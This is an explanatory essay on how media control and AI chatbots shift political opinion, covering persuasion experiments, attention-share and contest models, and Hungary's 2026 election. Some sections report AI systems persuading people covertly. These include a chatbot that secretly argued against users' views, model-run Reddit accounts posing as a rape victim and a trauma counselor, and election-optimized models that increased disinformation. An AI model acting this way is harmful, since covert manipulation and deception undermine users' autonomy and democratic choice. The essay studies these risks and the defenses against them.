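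News from the students who read foreign sites did not spread far. When one student learned of a censored event, a roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In Chen and Yang's simulation, this effect is too small to inform the whole student body if students get only free access. If every student also got the encouragement, enough would read foreign news to inform the rest. However, these were elite students, and Chen and Yang assume that the government would not respond.

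### Answers given from fear

The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when social or political pressure leads people to publicly express views they don't hold. This can make propaganda look more effective than it is. It may also make a one-sided flow of information more complete, because people who hear everyone around them praise the government may conclude that the praise is sincere.

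Researchers can partly get around this problem with a list experiment. They show one random group four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. Another group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, but the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 percent agree with it.

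Chen and Yang used this method to estimate how many of the students did not completely trust China's central government. The estimate was 69.7 percent, compared with 68.9 percent when they asked directly, so the students seem to have answered fairly honestly. But the test was imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.841 implies a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so as many as 8 or 9 percent of students could have been hiding their distrust.

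The result may not apply to other people or questions. The researchers had promised the students confidentiality and told them the study was independent of the government. Someone who gets a call from an unknown pollster has less reason to feel safe. Admitting to less than complete trust is also milder than saying that the government should fall. Finally, a list does not protect someone who agrees with every statement on it, because the total then reveals their answer.

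### How far an owner could swing an election

Nobody can observe the same election with and without a state's whole media system, so the economist Andrea Prat, in *Media Power* (2015), calculates the most that a media owner could achieve. The measure assumes that the owner cares only about helping one party and that the audience takes the news at face value (World Economic Forum, 2014). Prat also assumes that viewers do not switch away from an outlet when it becomes biased.

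The measure divides each voter's attention equally among the sources she follows, so if she follows four, each gets a quarter. An owner's attention share is the average, across all voters, of the fraction of attention that goes to the owner's sources. Because the measure starts from individual voters, it can combine television, newspapers and websites, and it could include AI assistants.

In a hypothetical group of ten voters, two get all their news from the owner's channel, two follow it and one other source, and six never watch it. The owner's attention share is (2 × 1 + 2 × ½) / 10, or 30 percent.

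In the simplest version, each voter remembers one news item and votes accordingly. Every item from the owner favors candidate B, and the other sources report fairly. If B would get a share s of the vote under fair reporting everywhere, and the owner's attention share is a, B now gets

a + (1 − a) × s

If the owner has 30 percent of all attention (a = 0.3), B reaches 50 percent of the vote even when s is only 0.286. The owner has then made up a deficit of 43 points, or a / (1 − a). This ratio grows faster than a and reaches 100 points when a is 0.5, so an owner with half of all attention could elect anyone.

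Not all real voters are this trusting, so suppose only a fraction n believe the owner, while the rest recognize the bias and vote as they would under fair reporting. B's share is then s + n × a × (1 − s). The table gives the percentage of the vote B would need under fair reporting in order to tie when the owner helps.

| Owner's attention share | Everyone believes the owner | A quarter do | 9 percent do |
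|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 44.4 | 48.7 | 49.5 |
| 30 percent | 28.6 | 45.9 | 48.6 |
| 60 percent | 0 | 41.2 | 47.1 |

A media owner's power depends at least as much on how many voters believe it as on how many it reaches. In Prat's American data, News Corp, which owned Fox News, could at most reverse an election that its side would otherwise lose by 22 points. Prat then used DellaVigna and Kaplan's results on Fox to estimate how many people biased coverage can sway, and found that 91 percent of voters were immune. Based on that estimate, News Corp had a 9 percent chance of being able to swing a presidential election.

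Kennedy and Prat (2019) extended the measure to other countries. Columbia Business School reports that in all 36 countries they studied, at least one media organization had an attention share of 8 percent or more. If a quarter of voters are naive, an organization with that share could move about 1 percent of the vote in a close race, which would change the margin by 2 points.

These figures are limits, not forecasts. An owner's audience usually includes many people who already support the owner's party, so the party cannot gain their votes. The calculation also covers only one election. It leaves out any effect that years of slanted news may have had on voters' values, which Prat's fair-reporting benchmark takes as given.

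### Hungary's 2026 election

Hungary shows that a government can dominate the media and still lose an election. After Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party returned to power in 2010, the state broadcaster followed the government's line and state advertising went largely to friendly outlets. In 2018, pro-government owners gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. Fidesz won about 54 percent of the vote in 2022. In April 2026, it lost to Tisza, the party of Péter Magyar, a former insider who had broken with the government only two years earlier.

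Orbán's government had bought and funded outlets, but independent news sites and a large commercial television channel kept operating, and voters could use foreign social media freely. Magyar became famous through an interview on a YouTube channel in 2024, then built a following on Facebook and toured small towns where people mostly heard the government's side. He reached enough people to make the flow of information two-sided, although the government still had far more outlets.

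Broadcasters also couldn't hide the state of the economy from voters, who saw sharp price rises when they shopped and had lived through several years of almost no growth. Magyar's past may have helped him too, because conservative voters couldn't easily dismiss him as a member of the old left-wing opposition.

Fidesz's defeat rules out the worst case in Prat's calculation, in which an owner with more than half of all attention can elect anyone. It doesn't show that the media had no effect. If Fidesz's outlets had 60 percent of Hungarians' attention and a quarter of voters believed them, the party would still have lost if its support under fair reporting was below 41 percent. Nobody knows what that support would have been, so the propaganda could have gained Fidesz several points or almost none.

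## AI persuasion: effect per conversation and number of people reached

Fidesz's outlets reached a large part of the Hungarian public but may have persuaded few of them. By contrast, AI chatbots seem to change people's opinions a good deal in political conversations but reach few people this way outside experiments.

A persuader's effect on a whole population is the product of two quantities:

change in the population = share of people reached × average change among them

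A campaign gains 0.4 points overall whether it reaches 2 percent of voters and moves them by an average of 20 points or reaches 40 percent and moves them by an average of one point. Reach and average effect correspond to the first two steps of Zaller's model, receiving a message and accepting it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply those steps to AI. They point out that almost all earlier experiments on AI persuasion measured only acceptance, because the experimenters arranged the exposure themselves.

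### How far one conversation moves people

At the end of 2024, chatbots were about as persuasive as good campaign material. Chen and colleagues had 5,198 Americans chat with a version of Anthropic's Claude, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, both effects had fallen to about 0.2 points. It made no difference whether the chatbot was presented as an AI or a human. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

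Other experiments from this period found that chatbots moved voters more than ads did. David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that promoted one candidate or the other, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Before the 2024 US election, about six minutes with a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the effect of the average ad tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved toward him by more than two points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, and the effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change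 political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained some weeks later.

Many Trump voters may just have come to dislike Harris a little less, so a 3.9-point move on a preference scale doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of them switched sides.

Opinions on policy moved further in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models that argued for one of 707 political positions. Two of the models also wrote one-off messages, and conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than these. The reported differences imply that reading a message shifted opinions by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained. In March 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and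 Le) reported that leading models were now more persuasive than standard campaign ads. The study tested seven models on 19,145 people, and Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used 18,978 conversations to test whether AI could persuade people better than a talented human, which the evidence above had not shown. In the experiments on political opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

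The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for coaching, where they practiced against the AI that had outperformed them and saw what it would have written in their place. The table gives the effects in points.

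| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length. It normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits in place, the gap was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

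The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect. The number of accurate claims correlated less closely, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. In Zaller's terms, the AI supplies more considerations. Tripling the number of claims raised the effect only from about 10 points to 14, which fits the diminishing returns in his formula for survey answers.

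The human canvassers in the experiment moved people by 6.9 points, compared with about half a point for personal contact in Kalla and Broockman's general election studies. Part of the difference is that the canvassers in the experiment argued about policies, not candidates. But the participants had also signed up, were being paid, and spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation. If these conditions made the human canvassers more persuasive, they probably did the same for the AI.

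Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, narrowing the AI's lead to 1.5 points.

Changes in opinion also don't reliably predict what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. People who learned a lot from a conversation tended to change their opinion but were not especially likely to sign.

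Hackenburg and colleagues also tested charitable giving. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may say little about larger donations. Voting costs no money, but voters in a national election usually have a party loyalty to follow or go against, and neither experiment involved one.

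### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned people a conversation about the subject being tested. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

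Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden persuader may have had less effect than the open conversation because it had fewer chances to discuss the policy. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might go eight weeks without mentioning economics. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. Secrecy itself probably didn't weaken the hidden persuader. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI argued with people who believed conspiracy theories, and telling them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect.

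The 1-point figure therefore reflects both how often the subject came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did, so it doesn't show that a hidden argument fails when someone reads it. The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce that error, but the true effect could still be zero or a few times the estimate.

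Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is convincing for people who never discuss politics with a chatbot. But many people do, and they fall between Kalla's groups because they chose the subject without asking to be persuaded. A slanted answer to a direct question about a tax proposal might change their opinions more than a passing remark would, but the experiment didn't assign anyone to ask such a question.

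### Getting people to talk

A campaign can only hold open conversations with people who are willing to talk. Chen and colleagues tried to recruit such people by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. They first spent about $200, and 55 people sent the chatbot at least one message. When they then offered $1 for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad (0.9%) sent at least two messages.

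At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. Chen and colleagues assume that each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, which gives 57,000 votes. The 5 points measure support for an immigration policy, so these are votes only in a loose sense.

They also estimate the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $74 for the chatbot and $100 for video ads. This comparison depends heavily on how much of the effect measured in a survey also occurs in real life. They assumed that all of it does for the chatbot but only 1 percent does for the ads, which was the lowest answer from 12 experts they had asked. The median answer was 14 percent, which would lower the cost of the ads to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the cost of the chatbot.

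By the 2026 midterm elections, campaigns were sending AI-written texts to voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day using material the campaign has approved. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used one. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted more voters to feel that someone was listening. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that companies train such bots to sound like the candidate. The bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this information to shape later messages.

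*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, targeting 10,000 voters would produce 170 replies and 17 to 34 conversations of that length. Without a comparable group texted by a volunteer instead of AI, this one campaign's figures can't show whether voters were avoiding AI or ignoring political texts in general.

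AI also loses much of its laboratory advantage over champion debaters when it persuades by text message. Few people will read 300-word replies on their phones, and the AI only equaled the debaters when its replies were 55 words long. A campaign could still use AI to hold thousands of text conversations at the level of a champion debater, which no campaign has ever been able to do, but only with voters who text back.

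### What the midterm results can show

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, according to Tadepalli, with Republicans accounting for about 90 percent of it. Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had been changing minds, voters should have swung late toward the side that used them most, so Republicans should have done better than the polls suggested.

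AI may have made the ad cheaper to produce, but viewers still can't question it or get an answer, so its failure is weak evidence about conversations with AI. The sum is also small compared with the billions that US campaigns spend on television, where even large advertising leads have usually shifted results by a point or less.

An effect of that size would be undetectable within a four-point polling error, which can have many other causes, such as a poor guess about who would turn out. The polls would also have missed only persuasion that happened after the interviews, since anyone won over in the summer would already have been counted as a Republican. A president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. For the same reasons, a Republican victory would have been poor evidence that AI persuasion works. A huge effect would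 be hard to reconcile with the result, but effects between zero and one or two points all fit it about equally well.

### Multiplying the two quantities

The response rates and effects above allow a rough estimate of how much AI persuasion could shift opinion across a whole population. The table assumes that half of all adults use an AI assistant. The 1-point and 21-point effects come from Kalla's experiment, and the 5-point effect comes from the tests on immigration policy.

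| Method | Share reached (percent) | Average change among them (points) | Change in the target population (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid invitation to chat, on Meta | 0.9 | 5 | 0.04 |
| AI texts, counting everyone who replies | 1.7 | 21 | 0.36 |
| AI texts, counting only long exchanges | 0.17 to 0.34 | 21 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Assistant that argues secretly | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Assistant that argues openly with every user | 50 | 21 | 10.5 |

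The weakest form of persuasion has a larger total effect than the texts because it reaches about 30 times as many people. Half a point is small, but it's enough to decide a very close election if it carries over to votes.

That condition is doubtful, and the calculation for texts makes other generous assumptions. It counts every reply as a full persuasive conversation, even a request to stop texting. It assumes that people who answer a campaign are as easy to persuade as paid participants, although many who answer may already support the candidate. It also ignores how the effect fades over time. If only about a seventh of it remained after several months, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, texts sent in the spring would have an effect of about 0.05 points in November.

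The figure for the secret assistant has different weaknesses. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed some people one way and some the other. A real persuader would push everyone in the same direction and could convert only those who disagreed. If half of the users already agreed, the gain would fall from 0.5 points to 0.25. On the other hand, an assistant doesn't stop after eight weeks. It could keep repeating its arguments as people forget them, like a newspaper or a cable channel, and the effect might grow if users came to trust it more. The calculation also leaves out opposing messages and the possibility that a journalist discovers what the assistant is doing.

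The last row uses the same effect per person as for the texts, so it shows how much the result depends on reach. It is not a forecast, because no company could make every user sit through a political argument.

### Is reach a lasting limit?

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between laboratory and field results will last. Some think attention is the main constraint and that better AI won't remove it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still follow little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that it will remain hard to change many people's opinions lastingly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also distinguishes the ability to persuade from real-world influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of online content usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive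 they are. They expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI improves, which would make it harder for bots to reach people.

Covert operations fit this view so far. OpenAI's first report on foreign groups using its models for propaganda, published in 2024, covered five operations, none of which had gained a real audience. Many had the AI write replies to their own posts because, as Tadepalli explains, nobody else was replying.

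People may also resent being approached. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them through a human or a chatbot, and describes one penalty for outreach meant to persuade and another for using AI. If voters punish campaigns for this, losses among the people they annoy would offset some of the gains from successful conversations. But people may react differently to a real message than they say they would to an imagined one, and labels saying that an AI wrote a message have not so far made it less persuasive.

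The other view is that campaigns have barely started using AI to talk with voters. In a 2026 survey by Anchor Change, 87 percent of campaign professionals used AI at least several times a week, mostly for research, monitoring the news and drafting. Only 18 percent used it for chatbots or automated replies to voters. The response rate in the first election with such texts may be low because campaigns used them clumsily, and it may be a poor guide to later results, as early television ads were to later ones.

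Laboratory tests may understate what the models can do, because ethics rules stop researchers from letting them lie. Linch cites a covert and widely condemned experiment by Zurich researchers on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. OpenAI had estimated, based on ratings by paid readers, that its model GPT-4o argued better than about 78 percent of the forum's human users. On the forum itself, accounts run by the same model did better than 98 percent of users. The accounts used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. This is field evidence of strong persuasion, but the forum's users had come to hear arguments against their own views, so the accounts did not have to find an audience.

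Linch still gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of impact in the world, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include attracting attention and building relationships. That seems fair for 2026. There is good evidence that reach is the limit today, but the case that it will remain so rests mostly on how little attention people have paid to politics in the past. Chatbots had perhaps 121 million daily users in March 2025, by an estimate Chen and colleagues cite, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to them every week. Whoever runs a popular assistant doesn't need to buy ads or send texts to start a conversation.

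Kalla's experiment is the hardest result to reconcile with the second view, because its participants were already using the chatbot and their opinions still hardly moved. But that chatbot discussed its subject only when it came up. An assistant that raised politics itself would expose users to much more persuasion, though it could drive them to a competitor if one were available.

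## Whether an AI lead could make the flow of messages one-sided

If reach is what limits AI persuasion today, an actor with far better AI than its rivals, or with the assistant that most people use, might escape the limit. Its messages could then dominate public debate the way a united leadership's do, and it might turn that dominance into political power. This argument has five premises:

1. Campaigns have small effects today because rivals are roughly matched.
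2. A lead in AI would give one actor far more persuasive capacity than its rivals.
3. Those rivals couldn't restore the balance in time.
4. The public would receive the leader's messages and accept them.
5. The change in opinion would last long enough to bring power.

The conclusion needs all five premises, but the last three tend to hold or fail together. If one company ran the assistant that nearly everyone used, rivals would struggle to answer its messages, more people would receive them, and the company could keep repeating them. Someone who gave each premise a 60 percent chance and multiplied the five probabilities would therefore get a misleadingly low figure of about 8 percent.

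Evidence from campaigns only partly supports the premise about matched rivals. Matching can explain why polls stay flat, but extra messages are weak mainly because of what voters already know and which party they support. The estimates of Sides and colleagues suggest that even an unanswered presidential television campaign would gain less than a percentage point. A lead in AI would probably matter least in a race between two famous politicians, and most on subjects where few people have a settled view, such as a treaty or a ballot measure.

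### Better messages, more messages and control of the channel

A lead in AI could give an actor better messages, more messages, or control of the channel, meaning the platform, news service or assistant through which people hear from both sides. Only an actor that controls the channel can make the flow one-sided by removing the other side's messages. A campaign with excellent chatbots and a million conversations a day still has an opponent whom voters can hear, so the flow is unequal but still two-sided.

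AI is much better at persuading people than humans are. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were, and none was higher than the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human.

A serious rival would have AI too, though perhaps an older model, and two AIs are likely to be much closer in persuasiveness than an AI and a canvasser. Chen and colleagues found that models from different companies differ in persuasiveness. However, Scientific American reports that a model's size had only a slight influence in the British experiments with nearly 77,000 people. An actor with the most capable AI could therefore persuade only slightly better than the runner-up. Training a model specifically to persuade might help more. According to *The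 Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, privileged access to such training could give powerful actors a substantial advantage.

A campaign that is willing to mislead could also gain an advantage over its opponent. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), language models that researchers had optimized to win simulated elections gained 4.9 percent in vote share, while their disinformation rose by 22.3 percent. The simulation is weak evidence of how many real votes such tactics would win, but it suggests that an honest campaign might have to choose between falling behind and copying its opponent.

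A big lead in volume is easier to imagine, because an actor with more computing power can hold more conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that companies, campaigns and governments could replace the professional persuaders they now employ for text campaigns with AI. But falling prices don't necessarily favor whoever is ahead, because cheap, widely available persuasive AI could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

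A persuader can control the channel without having better AI than other persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies that supply them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

### What a tenfold lead would be worth

The contest model from earlier needs only one change to include a lead in AI. Let each unit of A's effort count for k ordinary units:

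gain to A = β[ln(1 + k × x_A) − ln(1 + x_B)]

With β = 4 and 19 units of effort on each side, a tenfold lead (k = 10) gains A 4 × ln(191/20) ≈ 9.0 points. A twofold lead gains 2.7 points. In the formula, one excellent message is equivalent to several ordinary ones, so k can stand for quality, volume or both.

If A has no such lead but controls the channel, it gains 12 points by blocking all of B's messages and 7.7 points by blocking nine-tenths of them. The 7.7-point gain is nearly as large as the gain from making A's own campaign ten times as effective.

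These figures assume that voters have unlimited attention and no fixed loyalties. If voters can take in at most 40 units from A, its 190 effective units count as 40, and the gain from a tenfold lead in volume falls to 2.9 points. If three-quarters of voters also have fixed loyalties, the gain falls to 0.7 points.

But limited attention can help A if the two sides compete for it. If voters have room for 38 units in total, and messages fill that room in proportion to their numbers, A's 190 units take up about 34.5 and B's 19 take up about 3.5. A then gains 8.3 points, mostly by crowding B out. Governments that drown out dissent have found that a large enough flood of messages can work like control of the channel. Flooding works less well where people choose whom to listen to, because B's supporters will look for B's messages among A's.

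| A's gain in points | Every voter can be moved | Only a quarter can be |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold lead, unlimited attention | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Tenfold lead, voters take in at most 40 units from A | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Tenfold lead, both sides share room for 38 units | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| No lead, but A blocks all of B's messages | 12.0 | 3.0 |

The numbers are illustrative, but a quarter isn't an unreasonable guess for a presidential race, given how many partisans decide before the campaign officially begins. Even a 2-point shift would decide many elections, though it is far smaller than the swings of tens of points that have sometimes followed agreement among leaders.

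B's effort might not stay at 19 units, since a candidate who is far behind may spend less, as in the model by Acharya and colleagues. A lead that made the race look hopeless could therefore lead the opposition to send fewer messages, even if its access to the channel were unrestricted.

### Hearing one AI or two

Several experiments compare people who hear a single AI with people who hear two AIs argue opposite sides. Researchers designed these experiments to test whether AI debates help people judge what is true, but the results also show how much an opposing AI reduces the first one's influence.

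In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with skeptical views. Participants judged whether a claim about the disease was true, then questioned either one AI that argued for an assigned answer or two AIs that argued for opposite answers, and judged the claim again. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two AIs and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with one.

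The lone AI changed far more minds. When it argued against a person's first answer, the person ended up agreeing with it in about 60 percent of sessions, by a calculation from the published figures. It was more convincing when it was right, but people who had begun with the correct answer kept it only 49.3 percent of the time against a lone AI that was wrong. With two AIs, everyone heard a case against their first answer, yet they changed it in only about 26 percent of sessions. (Some of this movement is noise, since people changed their answer 14 percent of the time even when the lone AI agreed with them.)

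This compares an unopposed persuader fairly directly with an opposed one, and the opponent prevented more than half of the changes. People who heard both AIs still moved toward the truth on average, so an actor with a weak case has the most to lose from a competent opponent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for unfamiliar scientific and technological topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person saw only one debate, so earlier debates could not have influenced them. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with two AIs but changed little with one, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The two-AI group began below 50 percent, so guessing again at random would have raised its score a little, but not to 57.6 percent.

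In both studies the two sides used the same model, so the results don't show how well a weaker AI could defend its side against a stronger one. The questions also had correct answers, and on an obscure scientific topic people don't have party loyalty as a reason to resist evidence. The researchers made sure that people heard both AIs, whereas in daily life someone with a question may well ask only one assistant.

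### How a channel can tilt debate

An owner can slant a channel without blocking any messages. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or polish social media posts, with instructions to preserve the writer's meaning. The models still pushed the posts in consistent directions, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

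Small edits can add up as people respond to one another. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model, each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with their contacts' opinions, which they see only after the AI has altered them. They compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion who influences everybody.

Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and weights their original opinion at 20 percent and other people's apparent opinions at 80 percent. The AI edits each post to move it a twentieth of the way toward 80. One edit takes a post from 50 to 51.5, which few writers would notice. But readers shift slightly in response, the AI edits their posts as well, and opinion eventually settles at 55, a shift more than three times as large as that first edit.

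This example assumes that the AI edits every post and that people learn nothing from outside the network. Writers can also reject an edit, and LinkedIn has since dropped a feature of this kind. Still, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a platform can control such a bias. On X, users can ask an AI, Grok, to explain a post. When the researchers tested Grok with the feature's published instructions, it more often supplied supportive context for posts against abortion than for posts in favor of abortion rights. They traced the difference to a single guideline from X, which they could do only because the company had made the instructions public.

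In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions even when the researchers hadn't told it to persuade anyone. A company could therefore push opinion in one direction without intending to, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was deliberate.

How much this matters depends on the channel's share of public attention and on how many people believe it, as in Prat's calculation for media owners.

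### What would restore the balance

Rival laboratories are the most obvious source of opposing messages. As long as several companies offer models of similar quality, a campaign that one company turns away can go to another, and users who dislike an assistant's slant can switch. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more protection against a one-sided flow because a developer can't easily withdraw them or later restrict the arguments they produce.

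Newspapers, broadcasters and parties can reply without AI, and they have audiences who already trust them. They don't have to match the leader to make a large difference. In the contest model, a tenfold stronger A would gain 21 points against a silent opponent but only 9 against an ordinary campaign. AI can also protect people directly. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which private advice from a second AI more than halved how often a manipulative AI succeeded.

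How fast rivals respond also matters. If A gains its 9 points and B then catches up completely, only about 1 point is left ten weeks later, assuming 80 percent of a lead in the polls survives each week. But if B catches up only after the election, its response comes too late. An actor with a temporary advantage would therefore do best to save it for the last weeks of a campaign, when opponents have no time to copy it.

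A dominant assistant or platform could delay the response much longer by keeping rivals away from its users. An owner backed by the state could go further, since a government can ban competing models, block foreign ones and punish journalists who complain. The flow might then become one-sided even if the AI were no more persuasive than a newspaper.

Secrecy would also delay a response, because opponents can't answer messages they don't know about. Rival campaigns can record a television ad, but they can't see a private conversation unless a user shares it. Secrecy is harder to keep at scale, though. An assistant that openly praised one candidate to millions of users would produce millions of transcripts, and any user could publish one. Kalla's hidden persuader, which waited for its subject to come up, changed people's opinions very little.

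### Would people accept the messages?

Rivals can weaken an AI's influence without out-arguing it if they can make people distrust it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that telling Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning that AI can be prompted to persuade reduced AI's effect on political opinions by about half.

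If a warning halved the effect of A's whole campaign and left B's alone, a tenfold lead would no longer be enough to put A ahead. With a β of 2 for A and 4 for B, A would finish about 1.5 points behind. This probably overstates the effect of a warning, because participants saw the warnings just before they talked with the AI, and a public announcement would be easier to miss or forget. Each side would also accuse the other's AI of bias. Someone who controls the channel can also keep warnings out, so whether people accept the messages depends partly on whether rivals can still reach those people.

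People's dislike of AI outreach may be a weaker obstacle than it seems. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, people penalized the use of AI, but it didn't make them less willing to take part.

Party loyalty remains a barrier to persuasion in elections. In the 2024 experiment with voters, chatbots warmed people to the opposing candidate but seldom changed how they planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Scientific American adds that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. In Zaller's model, hearing few political messages normally protects such people. An assistant they used every day for other things could remove this protection, as a very prominent message does.

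### From opinion to power

Even a large shift in opinion brings power only if it lasts until the decision it is meant to influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of one conversation had mostly faded after five to ten months, so a persuader would need to either reach people shortly before the decision or keep reaching them until then. A persuader that won an election would need less persuasion afterward, because a government keeps its powers when its poll numbers fall and could use them to take over more of the media.

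*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out what leaders would do with cheaper persuasion. A ruling elite needs majority support for a policy and can pay to shift opinion, but it doesn't know which policy it will want in the next period. With no rival, it never pushes opinion further from an even split, so it doesn't seek the near-unanimity that people tend to associate with propaganda. If 70 percent of the public opposes what it wants, for example, and it acts at all, it brings opposition down toward 50 percent and no further, because an evenly divided public is the cheapest to move again. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves opinion toward the middle faster.

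When two opposed elites take turns in power, each has a reason to build majorities that are too expensive for the other to undo. Suppose getting its way on a policy is worth as much to an elite as a 20-point shift in opinion costs. A 70 percent majority is then safe, because the next ruler would gain nothing by paying to bring it down to 50. In Kunievsky's numerical examples, the cost rises with the square of the shift. If persuasion became four times cheaper, the same money would buy a 40-point shift, and a majority would have to reach 90 percent to be safe. If persuasion became much cheaper than that, no majority would be safe.

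Cheap persuasion would therefore make power harder to hold, provided both sides had it. Kunievsky assumes that they face the same costs and that only the ruling side shapes opinion in each period. If costs fell for only one elite, the same logic suggests that power would be easier for that elite to hold, since it could cheaply build a majority its rival couldn't afford to reverse.

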